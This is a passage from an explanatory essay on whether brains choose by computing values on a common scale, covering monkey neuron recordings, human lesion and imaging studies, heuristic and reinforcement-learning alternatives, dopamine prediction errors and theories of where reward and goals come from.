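The most detailed evidence comes from monkeys. In a 2006 study, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys varying amounts of two juices, one on the left and one on the right, and each monkey chose by moving its eyes. The choices showed how much the monkey valued one juice relative to the other. For example, if a monkey offered three units of apple juice or one unit of grape juice takes the grape juice half the time, it values grape juice three times as much per unit (Harvard Gazette, 2007).

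Meanwhile, electrodes recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes the three kinds of neuron the study found. Suppose this monkey can have one unit of grape juice or four units of apple juice. To the monkey, the offers are worth 3 and 4 units of apple juice, so it will usually take the apple juice.

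- Offer value cells track the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey chooses it. A cell for grape juice would signal 3.
- Chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses, in this case 4.
- Taste cells signal only which juice it chose.

The signals stayed the same when the juices swapped sides, so the neurons were not tracking a location or an eye movement. These three quantities also explained the recordings better than many others, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them.

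Chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common scale. An offer value cell for apple juice might only be tracking the amount of apple juice, because in this experiment a juice's value rises in proportion to its amount. But a chosen value cell should respond about equally when the monkey takes three units of apple juice and when it takes one unit of grape juice, even though the drinks differ in both flavour and amount.

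Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found that the neurons tracking one juice responded the same way no matter which other juice was offered. This would explain why monkeys' choices are usually transitive. If an option's value doesn't depend on what else is available, always choosing the option with the higher value can't lead to circular choices.

The neurons adapt to the range of offers, though. If the largest offer of apple juice doubles, each extra unit changes the firing rate by about half as much. A monkey that simply compared firing rates would then want apple juice much less. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), changing the range did not alter the monkeys' preferences, so some other part of the process must correct for it. The snack bids that Glimcher described did shift with the range of recent snacks, so either people correct for the range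 less fully than monkeys or bidding works differently from choosing.

Besides the flavour and amount of a drink, orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys respond to the delay before it arrives and the effort it takes to get it. In one study, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons tracked the value implied by this trade.

A signal that tracks value might still have no influence on the choice, so researchers have also interfered with the region. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to switch off the corresponding area in mice choosing between juices. The mice's choices became more variable, and the rate at which they traded one juice for another changed erratically. In monkeys, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak electrical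 stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers without altering the value of either. These results show that the region contributes to choice, but they are weaker evidence about how, because researchers infer the values from the same choices that the interference disrupts.

### Brain scans and brain damage

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate how active each part of the brain is. Researchers most often associate value with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes, and the ventral striatum, deeper in the brain. According to Sripada, these regions become more active as the expected value of a good rises, they respond to goods as different as food, money and attractive faces, and their activity predicts how people will trade such goods against each other.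 For example, when people in a scanner bid for foods in an auction, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks how much they are willing to pay. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Oscar Bartra and colleagues pooled 206 fMRI studies of value. Some studies have used less familiar trade-offs, such as the probability of an electric shock against the number of shocks, or the number of lives at risk against the chance of rescuing them.

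Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that scans tend to find value signals closer to the midline of the brain than the recordings do, in areas that have few connections with the ones recorded in monkeys. Scans of monkeys have complicated the question of whether this mismatch reflects a difference between species. In *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017) found that activity in the monkeys' ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked value in the opposite direction from activity in humans.

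Joseph Kable and colleagues tested whether people need this region to choose consistently by studying people who had damage there, often from strokes, aneurysms or tumours. According to Medical Xpress (2011), participants completed a simple questionnaire, choosing between different combinations of juice boxes and chocolate bars. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues reported in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (2011) that people with the damage were more likely than others to violate GARP, the consistency test for purchases. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai concluded that such damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values.

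Kable later helped show that this conclusion was too strong. The 2011 test could not distinguish preferences that run in a circle from preferences that keep changing, and either can violate GARP. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between artworks, brands of chocolate and gambles. Each category had five items, and participants saw every pair 15 times. The researchers checked whether a changing mixture of consistent rankings, like Priya's in the earlier example, could explain the choices. The test is demanding, since only about 5% of the possible patterns pass it.

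None of the 13 people with ventromedial damage showed a significant violation in any category, although four healthy people did for gambles. Yu and colleagues also showed participants a larger set of pairs once each. People with ventromedial damage went against their own overall ranking in 9.93% of these choices, compared with 5.71% for healthy people. The damage therefore seems to make preferences less stable without making them circular. This effect may not be specific to the region, because people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes had a rate of 9.09%.

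Yu and colleagues suggest that several regions may contribute to valuation, so that the others can compensate when one is damaged. But they also consider that the ventromedial region may only help people repeat a ranking reliably, for instance by remembering what they chose before. The test can't show whether these people were using values at all, because someone who knew only the order of the five items, and not how much better one was than another, would also pass it.

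Another experiment found that damage to the region could improve decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) studied 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one person with damage on both sides of its ventromedial part. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet money on the result. Irrelevant factors, such as the size of their previous bet, influenced healthy people's bets, and the damage reduced some of these biases. This would be surprising if the region's only job were to supply accurate values.

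### Hayden and Niv's case against values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that people can work out values when they have to, but doubt that they usually do. Someone choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange if they are very thirsty, or the car if they have to travel, without knowing what either is worth.

Hayden and Niv argue that the signals in the orbitofrontal cortex might represent something other than value. A better reward attracts more attention, causes more arousal and makes an animal act more vigorously, so a neuron that responds to any of these will also seem to track value. Swapping the juices between left and right rules out the possibility that the neurons encode a plan to look in a particular direction, but they could still be responding to attention or arousal.

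A neuron might also respond to an option's identity. Suppose a neuron fires at a different, arbitrary rate for each of three options. The three rates can come in six orders, one of which matches the options' order of value and one of which reverses it. The firing rates of a third of such neurons would therefore appear to rise or fall steadily with value by chance. This is a serious problem for experiments with only a few rewards, but less so for the juice experiments, which varied the amounts as well as the flavours.

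In an influential early experiment, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this reflects a preference between the two options, which a brain could have only after comparing them. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute it to the neurons adapting to the range of rewards on offer. Their explanation is plausible given how the juice neurons adapt, but other experiments have also found responses that depend on the alternatives.

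Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a single scale, two 0.05 ml offers of juice presented together should produce the same activity as one 0.10 ml offer, even if the monkey has never seen that pair. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried this. If the test used only one juice, matching activity might show only that the neurons track the amount of liquid, so combining different juices would be more informative.

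Hayden and Niv also point out that measures of value disagree, as when Tom chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. If people looked up a stored value for each bet, their choices and prices should match. Hayden and Niv favour the view that people construct their preferences when asked. This evidence isn't decisive, because Tom might have a single value for each bet and still exaggerate the long shot's value when naming a price. But a theorist who lets values change with every question and recent event can explain any choice, and the values then add nothing to a list of those questions and events.

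Defenders of a common currency often ask how else a brain could compare unlike goods. To trade 100 goods against one another without a shared scale, it might have to store 4,950 exchange rates, one for each pair, instead of 100 values. Hayden and Niv answer that people can compare options one attribute at a time. Someone looking for a flat might choose the cheapest, or the one that is best on the most attributes out of price, size, location and amenities. In experiments that let people choose what information to look at, people tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving on to the next. We might expect someone working out the value of each flat to study one flat at a time instead.

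Honeybees choose a home without any one bee working out its overall value. Possible nest sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to the swarm, such as size and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately, before signalling how good the site seems. Sites then gain and lose supporters until one wins. A scout's signal would correlate weakly with the site's overall value, and a researcher who recorded it might mistake it for a measure of that value.

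### The priority heuristic

A heuristic is a simple rule for making a decision without considering all the information. In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed one called the priority heuristic for choices between gambles. When neither gamble can lose money, it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest amounts the gambles could pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
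2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting those smallest amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance of its minimum.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

This rule produces the Allais choices. When one option is a certain £1 million and the other might pay nothing, the minimums differ by £1 million, which is more than a tenth of the £5 million top prize, so a person following the rule takes the certain million at step 1. In the other pair, both gambles could pay nothing, with chances of 89% and 90%. These are too close to decide the choice at step 2, so the person picks the gamble with the £5 million prize.

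It also produces Tversky's circular choices. Neighbouring gambles differed by 1/24 in their chance of winning, or about 4 percentage points, so the person takes the one with the larger prize. The first and last gambles differed by about 17 points, so the person takes the one with the better chance. The person never combines a prize with a probability to get an overall value.

However, the rule can't describe every choice between gambles. Someone following it would also take a certain £12 over a 99% chance of £100, which few people would do. To avoid such mistakes, a person would have to recognise when one gamble is obviously better before applying the rule, and the rule doesn't explain how they would do that.

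### A heuristic that mimics a utility function

A person following the priority heuristic chooses differently from someone who maximises expected utility, so an experimenter could tell them apart. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) describes another heuristic that produces exactly the same choices as maximising utility.

In the simplest case, someone wants to pick whichever of two gambles pays more on average. They could multiply each gamble's prize by its probability and compare the results. Or they could check whether the probabilities or the prizes differ more in proportion to their average, and choose using only that attribute. Suppose one gamble offers a 60% chance of £10 and the other a 40% chance of £14. The probabilities differ by 20 percentage points, which is 40% of their average, and the prizes differ by £4, which is 33% of theirs.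 The person therefore chooses by probability and takes the 60% chance of £10, which is also worth more on average (£6 compared with £5.60).

To see why the two methods always agree, let $P$ and $R$ be the average probability and the average prize, and let $p$ and $r$ be half the differences between the gambles. The first gamble pays more on average if

$$(P+p)(R+r) > (P-p)(R-r)$$

Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling gives

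$$\frac{p}{P} > -\frac{r}{R}$$

If the first gamble has the higher probability and the smaller prize, it has the higher expected value exactly when the probabilities differ by a larger proportion than the prizes do. The same method works if the person's utility for money is curved or if they distort probabilities, as in prospect theory, provided that the utility of the prize is still multiplied by the weight given to its probability.

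No amount of data on choices could distinguish these methods, and brain data might not either. Piantadosi and Hayden simulated many pairs of gambles and found that the difference between the gambles on the deciding attribute had a correlation of 0.83 with the difference in expected value. A neuron that tracked only the deciding attribute could therefore easily be mistaken for one that tracked value. Brain scans also average over many neurons, so if some neurons tracked only probability and their neighbours only prizes, the area as a whole could seem to track value even though none of its neurons did.

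Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a commentary on that paper, objected that the heuristic fails even for a simple choice between apple juice and orange juice. One probability can be larger than another, but apple flavour cannot be larger than orange flavour, so a chooser can compare the juices only by how much they value them. Much of the neural evidence comes from choices of this kind, so Padoa-Schioppa concluded that the heuristic could not explain it away.

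In *Response* (2015), Piantadosi and Hayden answered that the brain could use a table that assigns a number to each flavour. For the monkey in the earlier example, the table might assign 1 to apple and 3 to grape. When the monkey can have one unit of grape juice or four of apple, the flavour numbers differ by 100% of their average and the amounts by 120%, so it chooses by amount and takes the apple juice. With two units of apple juice instead of four, the amounts differ by 67%, so it chooses by flavour and takes the grape juice. It makes the right choice both times without calculating what either offer is worth.

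Even on this answer, Padoa-Schioppa is partly right, since the 3 in the table measures how much better grape juice is than apple juice on a shared scale. Choosing between different kinds of goods seems to require such a scale, even if the brain never works out a total for each offer.

Padoa-Schioppa also objected that the method can't handle lottery tickets with different prices, because a ticket's worth is its prize times its probability, minus its cost. Piantadosi and Hayden showed that a similar rearrangement works. If $c$ is half the difference in cost, the first ticket is better when

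$$\frac{p}{P} + \frac{r}{R} > \frac{c}{PR}$$

Suppose one ticket costs £30 and gives a 50% chance of £100, while the other costs £14 and gives a 30% chance of £100. The left side is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the right side is 8/40 = 0.2, so the first ticket is better. After subtracting their prices, the tickets are worth £20 and £16 on average, though the calculation uses neither figure. But the person still has to multiply the average probability by the average prize, so the method no longer saves much work.

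Piantadosi and Hayden don't think people usually choose this way, and their heuristic covers only choices between two options. They use it to show that a correlation between brain activity and value doesn't prove that the brain computes values. They also suggest how an experiment could detect the heuristic. If people used it, their brain activity should depend on which attribute decides the choice, and the process of picking an attribute should be most active when the options differ by similar proportions on both attributes.

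### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv's other alternative to values comes from reinforcement learning. Some reinforcement learning methods learn how much reward to expect from each action, while others learn a policy directly, by increasing the probability of actions that turned out well.

Suppose an animal can take four actions, which earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A system that learns values would learn those four numbers. A system that learns a policy directly might learn to always take the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Those weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

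Hayden and Niv think some experiments on people fit this second kind of learning better. In one, participants learned to choose the better of two options that sometimes rewarded them, and the better of two that sometimes punished them. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing option, they tended to pick the punishing one. This makes sense if they had learned to prefer that option to its usual partner without learning what either was worth. However, they would make the same mistake if they had learned each option's value relative to its usual partner.

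Sripada argues that even a system of this kind depends on value, and illustrates the dispute with rock-paper-scissors. The player learns by a policy gradient method. It starts with arbitrary probabilities for rock, paper and scissors, then raises the probability of moves that led to more reward and lowers that of moves that led to less. Eventually it plays each move a third of the time. Hayden and Niv would say that these probabilities only specify how often to make each move and don't represent its value.

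Sripada replies that the probabilities do carry information about value, because they imply that playing each move a third of the time maximises expected value. This is not very convincing. If the winner of each round gets £1 and nobody else gets anything, each move is worth about 33p on average against an opponent who plays all three equally often, or about £33 if the prize is £100. The probabilities are a third in both cases, so they don't reveal what a move is worth.

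Sripada's other reply is better. The learning method needs a single measure of the player's reward to calculate how far to adjust each probability. If the rewards include both food and safety, that measure has to combine them, as a common currency is supposed to do. In Sripada's terms, the system uses value in the learning phase but not in the decision phase.

Hayden and Niv largely accept this. They say that adding up different kinds of reward presupposes a common scale, though not one that meets all of economists' requirements for consistency. But they deny that the brain must consult such a scale when it chooses. The disagreement is therefore partly about which choices to call value-based. By Sripada's standard, the version of Ruth whose drowsy afternoons gradually changed her lunches would be using value, even though her learning only improved an objective and she never compared two dishes.

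### Several systems in one brain

The brain probably contains more than one system for choosing actions. Soltani and Koechlin (2021), in *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, distinguish systems that use reward to link a situation directly to an action from systems that learn what each action leads to. Someone who has often bought bread might turn left at a corner because turning left there has been rewarded before. Or they might know that the bakery is on the left, and turn only if they want bread today. The direct link is quick to learn, but it can't adjust for their having just eaten.

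Brain damage can impair one kind of system and spare the other. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who ate a food until they had had enough of it. They had learned normally which actions brought rewards, and after eating they rated the food's pleasantness normally, but they kept choosing the action that produced it. They failed to use their accurate sense of how pleasant the food was when choosing what to do.

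Having several systems is a problem for the idea of a common currency because their outputs may not be comparable. In an example of Sripada's, a planning system estimates that option A is worth 12 and option B is worth 4, while a system that has learned a policy selects B without assigning values to the options. The difference of 8 can't be weighed against a selection that has no value attached.

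Sripada suggests that the brain compares the decision-making systems themselves. It could estimate the value of relying on each one from how accurate it has been, how fast it is and how much effort it takes, and then follow the better one. The brain could then compare ways of deciding on a single scale of value, even when the options had no common scale. In experiments by Wouter Kool and colleagues, people planned more when accurate choices earned more, but only in tasks where planning improved accuracy. This is better explained by people weighing the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes than by a simple rule of thinking harder when the stakes are high.

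Sripada applies the same idea to heuristics. A person must choose a heuristic before using it, and Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people learn from experience which strategies give good results for little time and effort. Their model predicted people's switches between strategies better than three simpler models did. Sripada admits that this evidence isn't decisive, and there are other ways to choose between systems. In Soltani and Koechlin's account, the prefrontal cortex tracks how reliably each set of learned associations predicts what will happen, and switches when the current set becomes unreliable. A set of associations can be reliable in this sense without being the most rewarding one to follow.

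### Whether this is still maximising a utility function

Sripada concedes that context effects, such as the similarity effect, refute the kind of common currency that economists define by axioms, and that people who use a heuristic don't choose between the options directly by their value. Sripada still defends the mechanistic claim that the brain uses quantities of value to choose, to learn or to select a method of choosing.

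Each part of this claim differs from the claim that a person maximises a utility function. The values that the brain builds up while deciding can depend on the other options, as with the job candidates, so the choices may not fit any utility function. When value guides only learning, a person can keep acting out of habit after their needs change, like the patients who kept working for food they no longer wanted. When the brain compares ways of deciding, it ranks planning against habit, or one heuristic against another, and a strategy that works well on average can still lead someone to make a choice that is inconsistent with their others.

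Conversely, choices that fit a utility function do not show that the brain computes values. The worms' choices satisfied GARP, but a simple mechanism for swinging the head could explain them.

Sripada says the mechanistic claim could be false, for example if the brain relied on fixed rules or on rankings that leave out how much better one option is than another. Each part of the claim could be false on its own terms, but the claim becomes harder to refute as it gets broader. If an experiment shows that people choose without comparing values, a defender can say that they used value earlier, when they learned the policy or selected the heuristic.

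The narrower claim about options has good support in monkeys choosing between familiar juices. Neurons in one region track value across flavours, and interfering with that region disrupts choice. The claim has weaker support in people, whose choices can remain transitive after damage to the region most often associated with value in brain scans. The claim about learning could cover far more of human behaviour, including habits, but it requires the brain to have a reward signal that puts food, safety and company on the same scale.

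## Whether reward gives the brain an objective

A brain that learns from reward needs a signal of how well things have turned out. Since the 1990s, the leading candidate has been dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it received. If so, the brain's learning might have an objective like that of a reinforcement learning program, because it would gradually change behaviour to gain more reward.

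### Temporal-difference learning

The theory comes from a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. In temporal-difference learning, a program estimates the value of each situation, which is the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Each time it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates

$$\text{error} = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

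Here $r$ is the reward the program has just received, $V$ is its estimate of a situation's value, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. The first two terms form a new estimate of $V(\text{now})$, which the program makes after seeing what happened. It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the program's value estimates are 4 for the old situation and 5 for the new one. The new estimate for the old situation is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the error is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program corrects a tenth of the error, and $V(\text{now})$ rises from 4 to 4.15.

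The same formula describes how an animal might learn that juice follows a bell. The first time, the juice is unexpected, so a drop worth 1 produces an error of 1. After many repetitions, the animal values the moment after the bell at 1, and the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. The bell still comes without warning, so it now produces an error of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the bell rings and no juice follows, the error is −1.

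These corrections make the animal's predictions more accurate. To get more juice, it also has to use the errors to change what it does, for example by repeating actions that led to a positive error.

### The match with dopamine

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much as the formula predicts. The neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons followed this pattern. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in several species.

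Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. A rat that already knows one cue predicts food will learn little about a second cue presented alongside it, because the food is no longer a surprise. When researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats learned about the second cue anyway. Briefly inhibiting the neurons had the effect of a negative error. This is good evidence that a quantity in the brain corresponds to the error in the formula and changes what animals learn.

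In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) connected this signal with economists' idea of utility. They measured two monkeys' utilities for juice by offering them gambles between two equally likely amounts, much as the observer did with Maya's drinks. With the utility of 0.1 ml set to 0 and that of 1.2 ml set to 1, the amount with a utility of 0.5 was 0.76 ml on one day. They used further gambles to plot a full utility curve for each monkey, and both curves rose slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The curves predicted well how the monkeys would value 12 new gambles.

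The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received juice without having to choose. A cue signalled one of three gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, or 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The larger prize was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, so an error in millilitres would have been the same each time. But the neurons responded about twice as strongly to the larger prize in the middle gamble, where the utility curve was steepest. Their responses therefore reflected marginal utility, the extra utility that a little more juice brings.

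This is some of the best evidence that a utility function inferred from choices corresponds to something in the brain. It also suggests how the two could be linked, since an animal that learned from errors measured in utility would come to value each gamble at its expected utility. The evidence is weaker for disappointments, because responses to the smaller prizes did not vary significantly with marginal utility across all the neurons. This may be because dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to fire less. The curves also describe only how two monkeys valued one kind of juice, so they can't establish a utility function for everything a monkey wants.

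### Dopamine signals that are not about reward

Some dopamine neurons do not signal reward errors. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Mice heard mostly low or mostly high tones, which indicated whether to go to the left or right port for a reward. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of its brain, but hardly responded to the reward.

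The researchers propose that this signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly the sound had led it to expect that action. If a mouse hears a low tone and goes left, having expected to do so with a strength of 0.6 out of 1, the error is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the link between the tone and going left grows from 0.6 to 0.64, whether or not the mouse finds a reward.

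Several results fit this account. The dopamine response shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the mice made the same movement. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference to the response. When the researchers triggered extra dopamine as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make that choice over the session. The stimulation did not bias the choice on that trial, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it. They seem to have learned to repeat the action without finding it more rewarding.

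Repetition can't teach the task by itself. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a system that learned only from action prediction errors kept repeating its initial random mixture of left and right. Combining it with a system that learned from reward made learning faster than using the reward system alone. The two kinds of learning seemed to have similar roles in the mice. Eleven mice with damage to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than ten undamaged mice and never performed as well. Switching off neurons there had little effect early in training, but a growing effect once mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

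Reward determines which actions the mouse starts to repeat, as a defender of the reward objective can point out, but the habit can continue after the reward stops. In the corresponding region of the primate brain, such associations can last more than 100 days without reward. The version of Ruth who always took the nearer dish had this kind of habit.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine also responds to sounds without reward in parts of the striatum where it signals reward errors. They played 14 rats pairs of sounds, always A before B and C before D, with no food or other reward. At first all four sounds caused similar bursts of dopamine. The bursts became smaller with repetition, but those for B and D shrank faster and further, as would be expected if the rats had learned that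 A predicted B and C predicted D.

Two further tests showed that the rats were learning which particular sound came next, not just getting used to the sounds. In five other rats, the researchers reversed the order, playing B before A and D before C, and the dopamine responses to B and D returned at once. In six more, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C, and the responses increased again, but more slowly.

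Costa and colleagues argue against the idea that new sounds are rewarding because they could carry useful information. If that were so, the responses to the unpredicted sounds, A and C, should have grown with training, as the response to B later did when food followed it, but they shrank. This is a good argument against the claim that the sounds were rewards in themselves. Dopamine could still signal how noticeable an event is, since unexpected events are more noticeable, but the researchers point out that noticeability in this sense also depends on errors in prediction.

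If both studies are right, dopamine can serve several objectives, because it helps animals gain rewards, repeat past actions and predict events that don't matter to them. Some theorists keep reward at the centre by proposing that different dopamine neurons track different kinds of value. Others think that dopamine signals errors in predictions about many features of the world, including value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference theory substantially or to abandon it.

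### Where reward comes from

Even the parts of the brain that do learn from reward need something to determine what counts as a reward. In a video game, the score rises when the player completes a level. Engineers training a self-driving car decide how many points it gains for arriving quickly and loses for breaking traffic laws. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that animals get no such score from nature, a problem they call the reward paradox. An animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and its brain has to work out how good they are.

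Evolution has probably wired the brain to find some sensations rewarding, such as sweetness and warmth. But the value of a hamburger also depends on whether a person is hungry, is nervous about an exam or has decided to be a vegetarian.

Juechems and Summerfield build on an older theory, in which the body has set-points, such as a desired level of food or water, and an animal acts to get closer to them. Reward is then the reduction in distance:

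$$R = \delta_{\text{before}} - \delta_{\text{after}}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the animal's current state and its set-points. Take an animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Measured as a straight line, its distance is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A unit of water reduces this to 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, while a unit of food reduces it to 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. The animal should drink. The next three units of water bring rewards of 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16, and a fifth would take it past the set-point and make things worse.

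This explains why the same drink can be delightful or unpleasant. It also turns different needs into one number, although Juechems and Summerfield present their theory as an alternative to a common currency. The monkeys in the juice experiment don't fit the simple version well. Their utility curves became steeper before they levelled off, whereas in this example each drink is worth less than the one before. Stauffer and colleagues also found no significant effect of how much juice the monkeys had already had that day, though the monkeys may never have come close to having enough.

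Juechems and Summerfield extend the theory to goals such as professional status and financial security. In one of their experiments, people ran a virtual zoo and earned money based on their number of lions or elephants, whichever was lower. When choosing new animals, participants gave about equal weight to the number on offer and to the imbalance in their zoo. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance. The payment rule made balance profitable, so the experiment shows that people can pursue a balance between goals but doesn't show that they usually do.

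Reward also doesn't always seem to come from meeting a need. Animals keep eating after researchers have put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. And the theory has no settled account of where the higher set-points come from. It would be circular to say that people choose goals because reaching them would be rewarding, and that reaching them is rewarding because they are goals. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals are steps towards simpler needs and that others come from friends or advertising, but admit that they don't know how people set goals.

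### An innate teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, gives evolution a larger role. On this account, the brain has a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and sends rewards and other signals to the learning part. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and children learn to talk partly because their steering systems reward different things.

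Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, gives the example of a person who tries a new food and finds it delicious. The steering part has just given them a new goal, and they may make elaborate plans to achieve it, such as switching to another supermarket. The steering part didn't need a model of supermarkets to give them that goal.

The steering part's lack of knowledge is a problem when the reward depends on an idea. Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. An innate circuit could hardly contain the concept of a scientist. Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when tickled because an innate circuit detects mild danger in a safe setting. An assessor learns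 which thoughts tend to come before laughter. As the child grows up, those thoughts become more abstract, and eventually a joke can set off the same innate reaction.

Songbirds show that a brain can generate its own rewards by comparing its performance with a memory. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the memory or further from it, and these signals fade when it sings to a potential mate. Even a small brain can have several teaching signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the region where flies learn associations.

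There is less evidence for the rest of the theory. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if these regions contained many specialised instructions. But the same regions control functions such as breathing and body temperature, which might also require many cell types. As Asterisk acknowledges, Byrnes has not fully worked out the biology or the algorithms of the Thought Assessors.

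If Byrnes is right, reward trains a person but isn't necessarily what the person wants. For example, someone who fears addiction may refuse to try a drug because they know it would produce a strong reward signal and give them a new goal. Byrnes thinks most productivity tricks are similar attempts to manage one's own future rewards.

### Goals that people make up

Bruce Masters had visited 46,495 pubs by 2014, a world record. An innate teacher doesn't easily explain why he did this. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) uses the example to argue that people invent new objectives as they go along. He proposes that they choose goals using a higher-level objective, which depends on what they currently expect of themselves.

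Under this proposal, a person gives themselves a reward for reaching a goal they have chosen, and prefers goals that promise to go better than expected. The quantity they maximise is the discounted sum of their future prediction errors. When these errors are added up, each estimate of a later situation's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels. What remains is

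$$U = V - \hat{V}$$

where $V$ is how much reward the person would really get by pursuing the goal and $\hat{V}$ is how much they expect. (The derivation assumes that their expectations change slowly.) Suppose Lena is thinking about learning to juggle. Its true value to her is 0.6, but she expects only 0.2, so $U$ is 0.4 and the goal is attractive. Once she can juggle and knows it, both numbers might be 0.9. $U$ is then 0, and she looks for something else to do. A goal that is hopeless, and that she knows to be hopeless, also scores 0.

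This would explain why people lose interest in things they have mastered, and why they don't decide to find everything rewarding. If they did, they would come to expect the reward and $U$ would fall to 0. Gershman allows that people may care about both $V$ and $U$, in which case they would still prefer a valuable goal to a worthless one after they had stopped learning.

Gershman cites experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. When an adult asked the children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach, but they tended to go for one they had to jump for when the adult suggested playing a game to get it. The children seem to have chosen a new goal and pursued it sensibly. This fits the theory, but they might simply enjoy jumping. Most of Gershman's evidence comes from earlier experiments that were not designed to test this formula. Nobody yet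 knows whether the formula predicts the goals people choose, or whether dopamine plays any part in choosing them.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle offers a single objective in place of all these rewards, the reduction of surprise. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\log p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability that the brain's model of the world gives it. Calculating surprise directly is often too difficult, so the brain is supposed to minimise free energy, which is never smaller than surprise:

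$$F = \sum_s q(s) \log \frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}$$

Here $q(s)$ is the probability the brain assigns to a possible cause $s$, and $p(o,s)$ is the joint probability of that cause and the observation $o$ under the brain's model.

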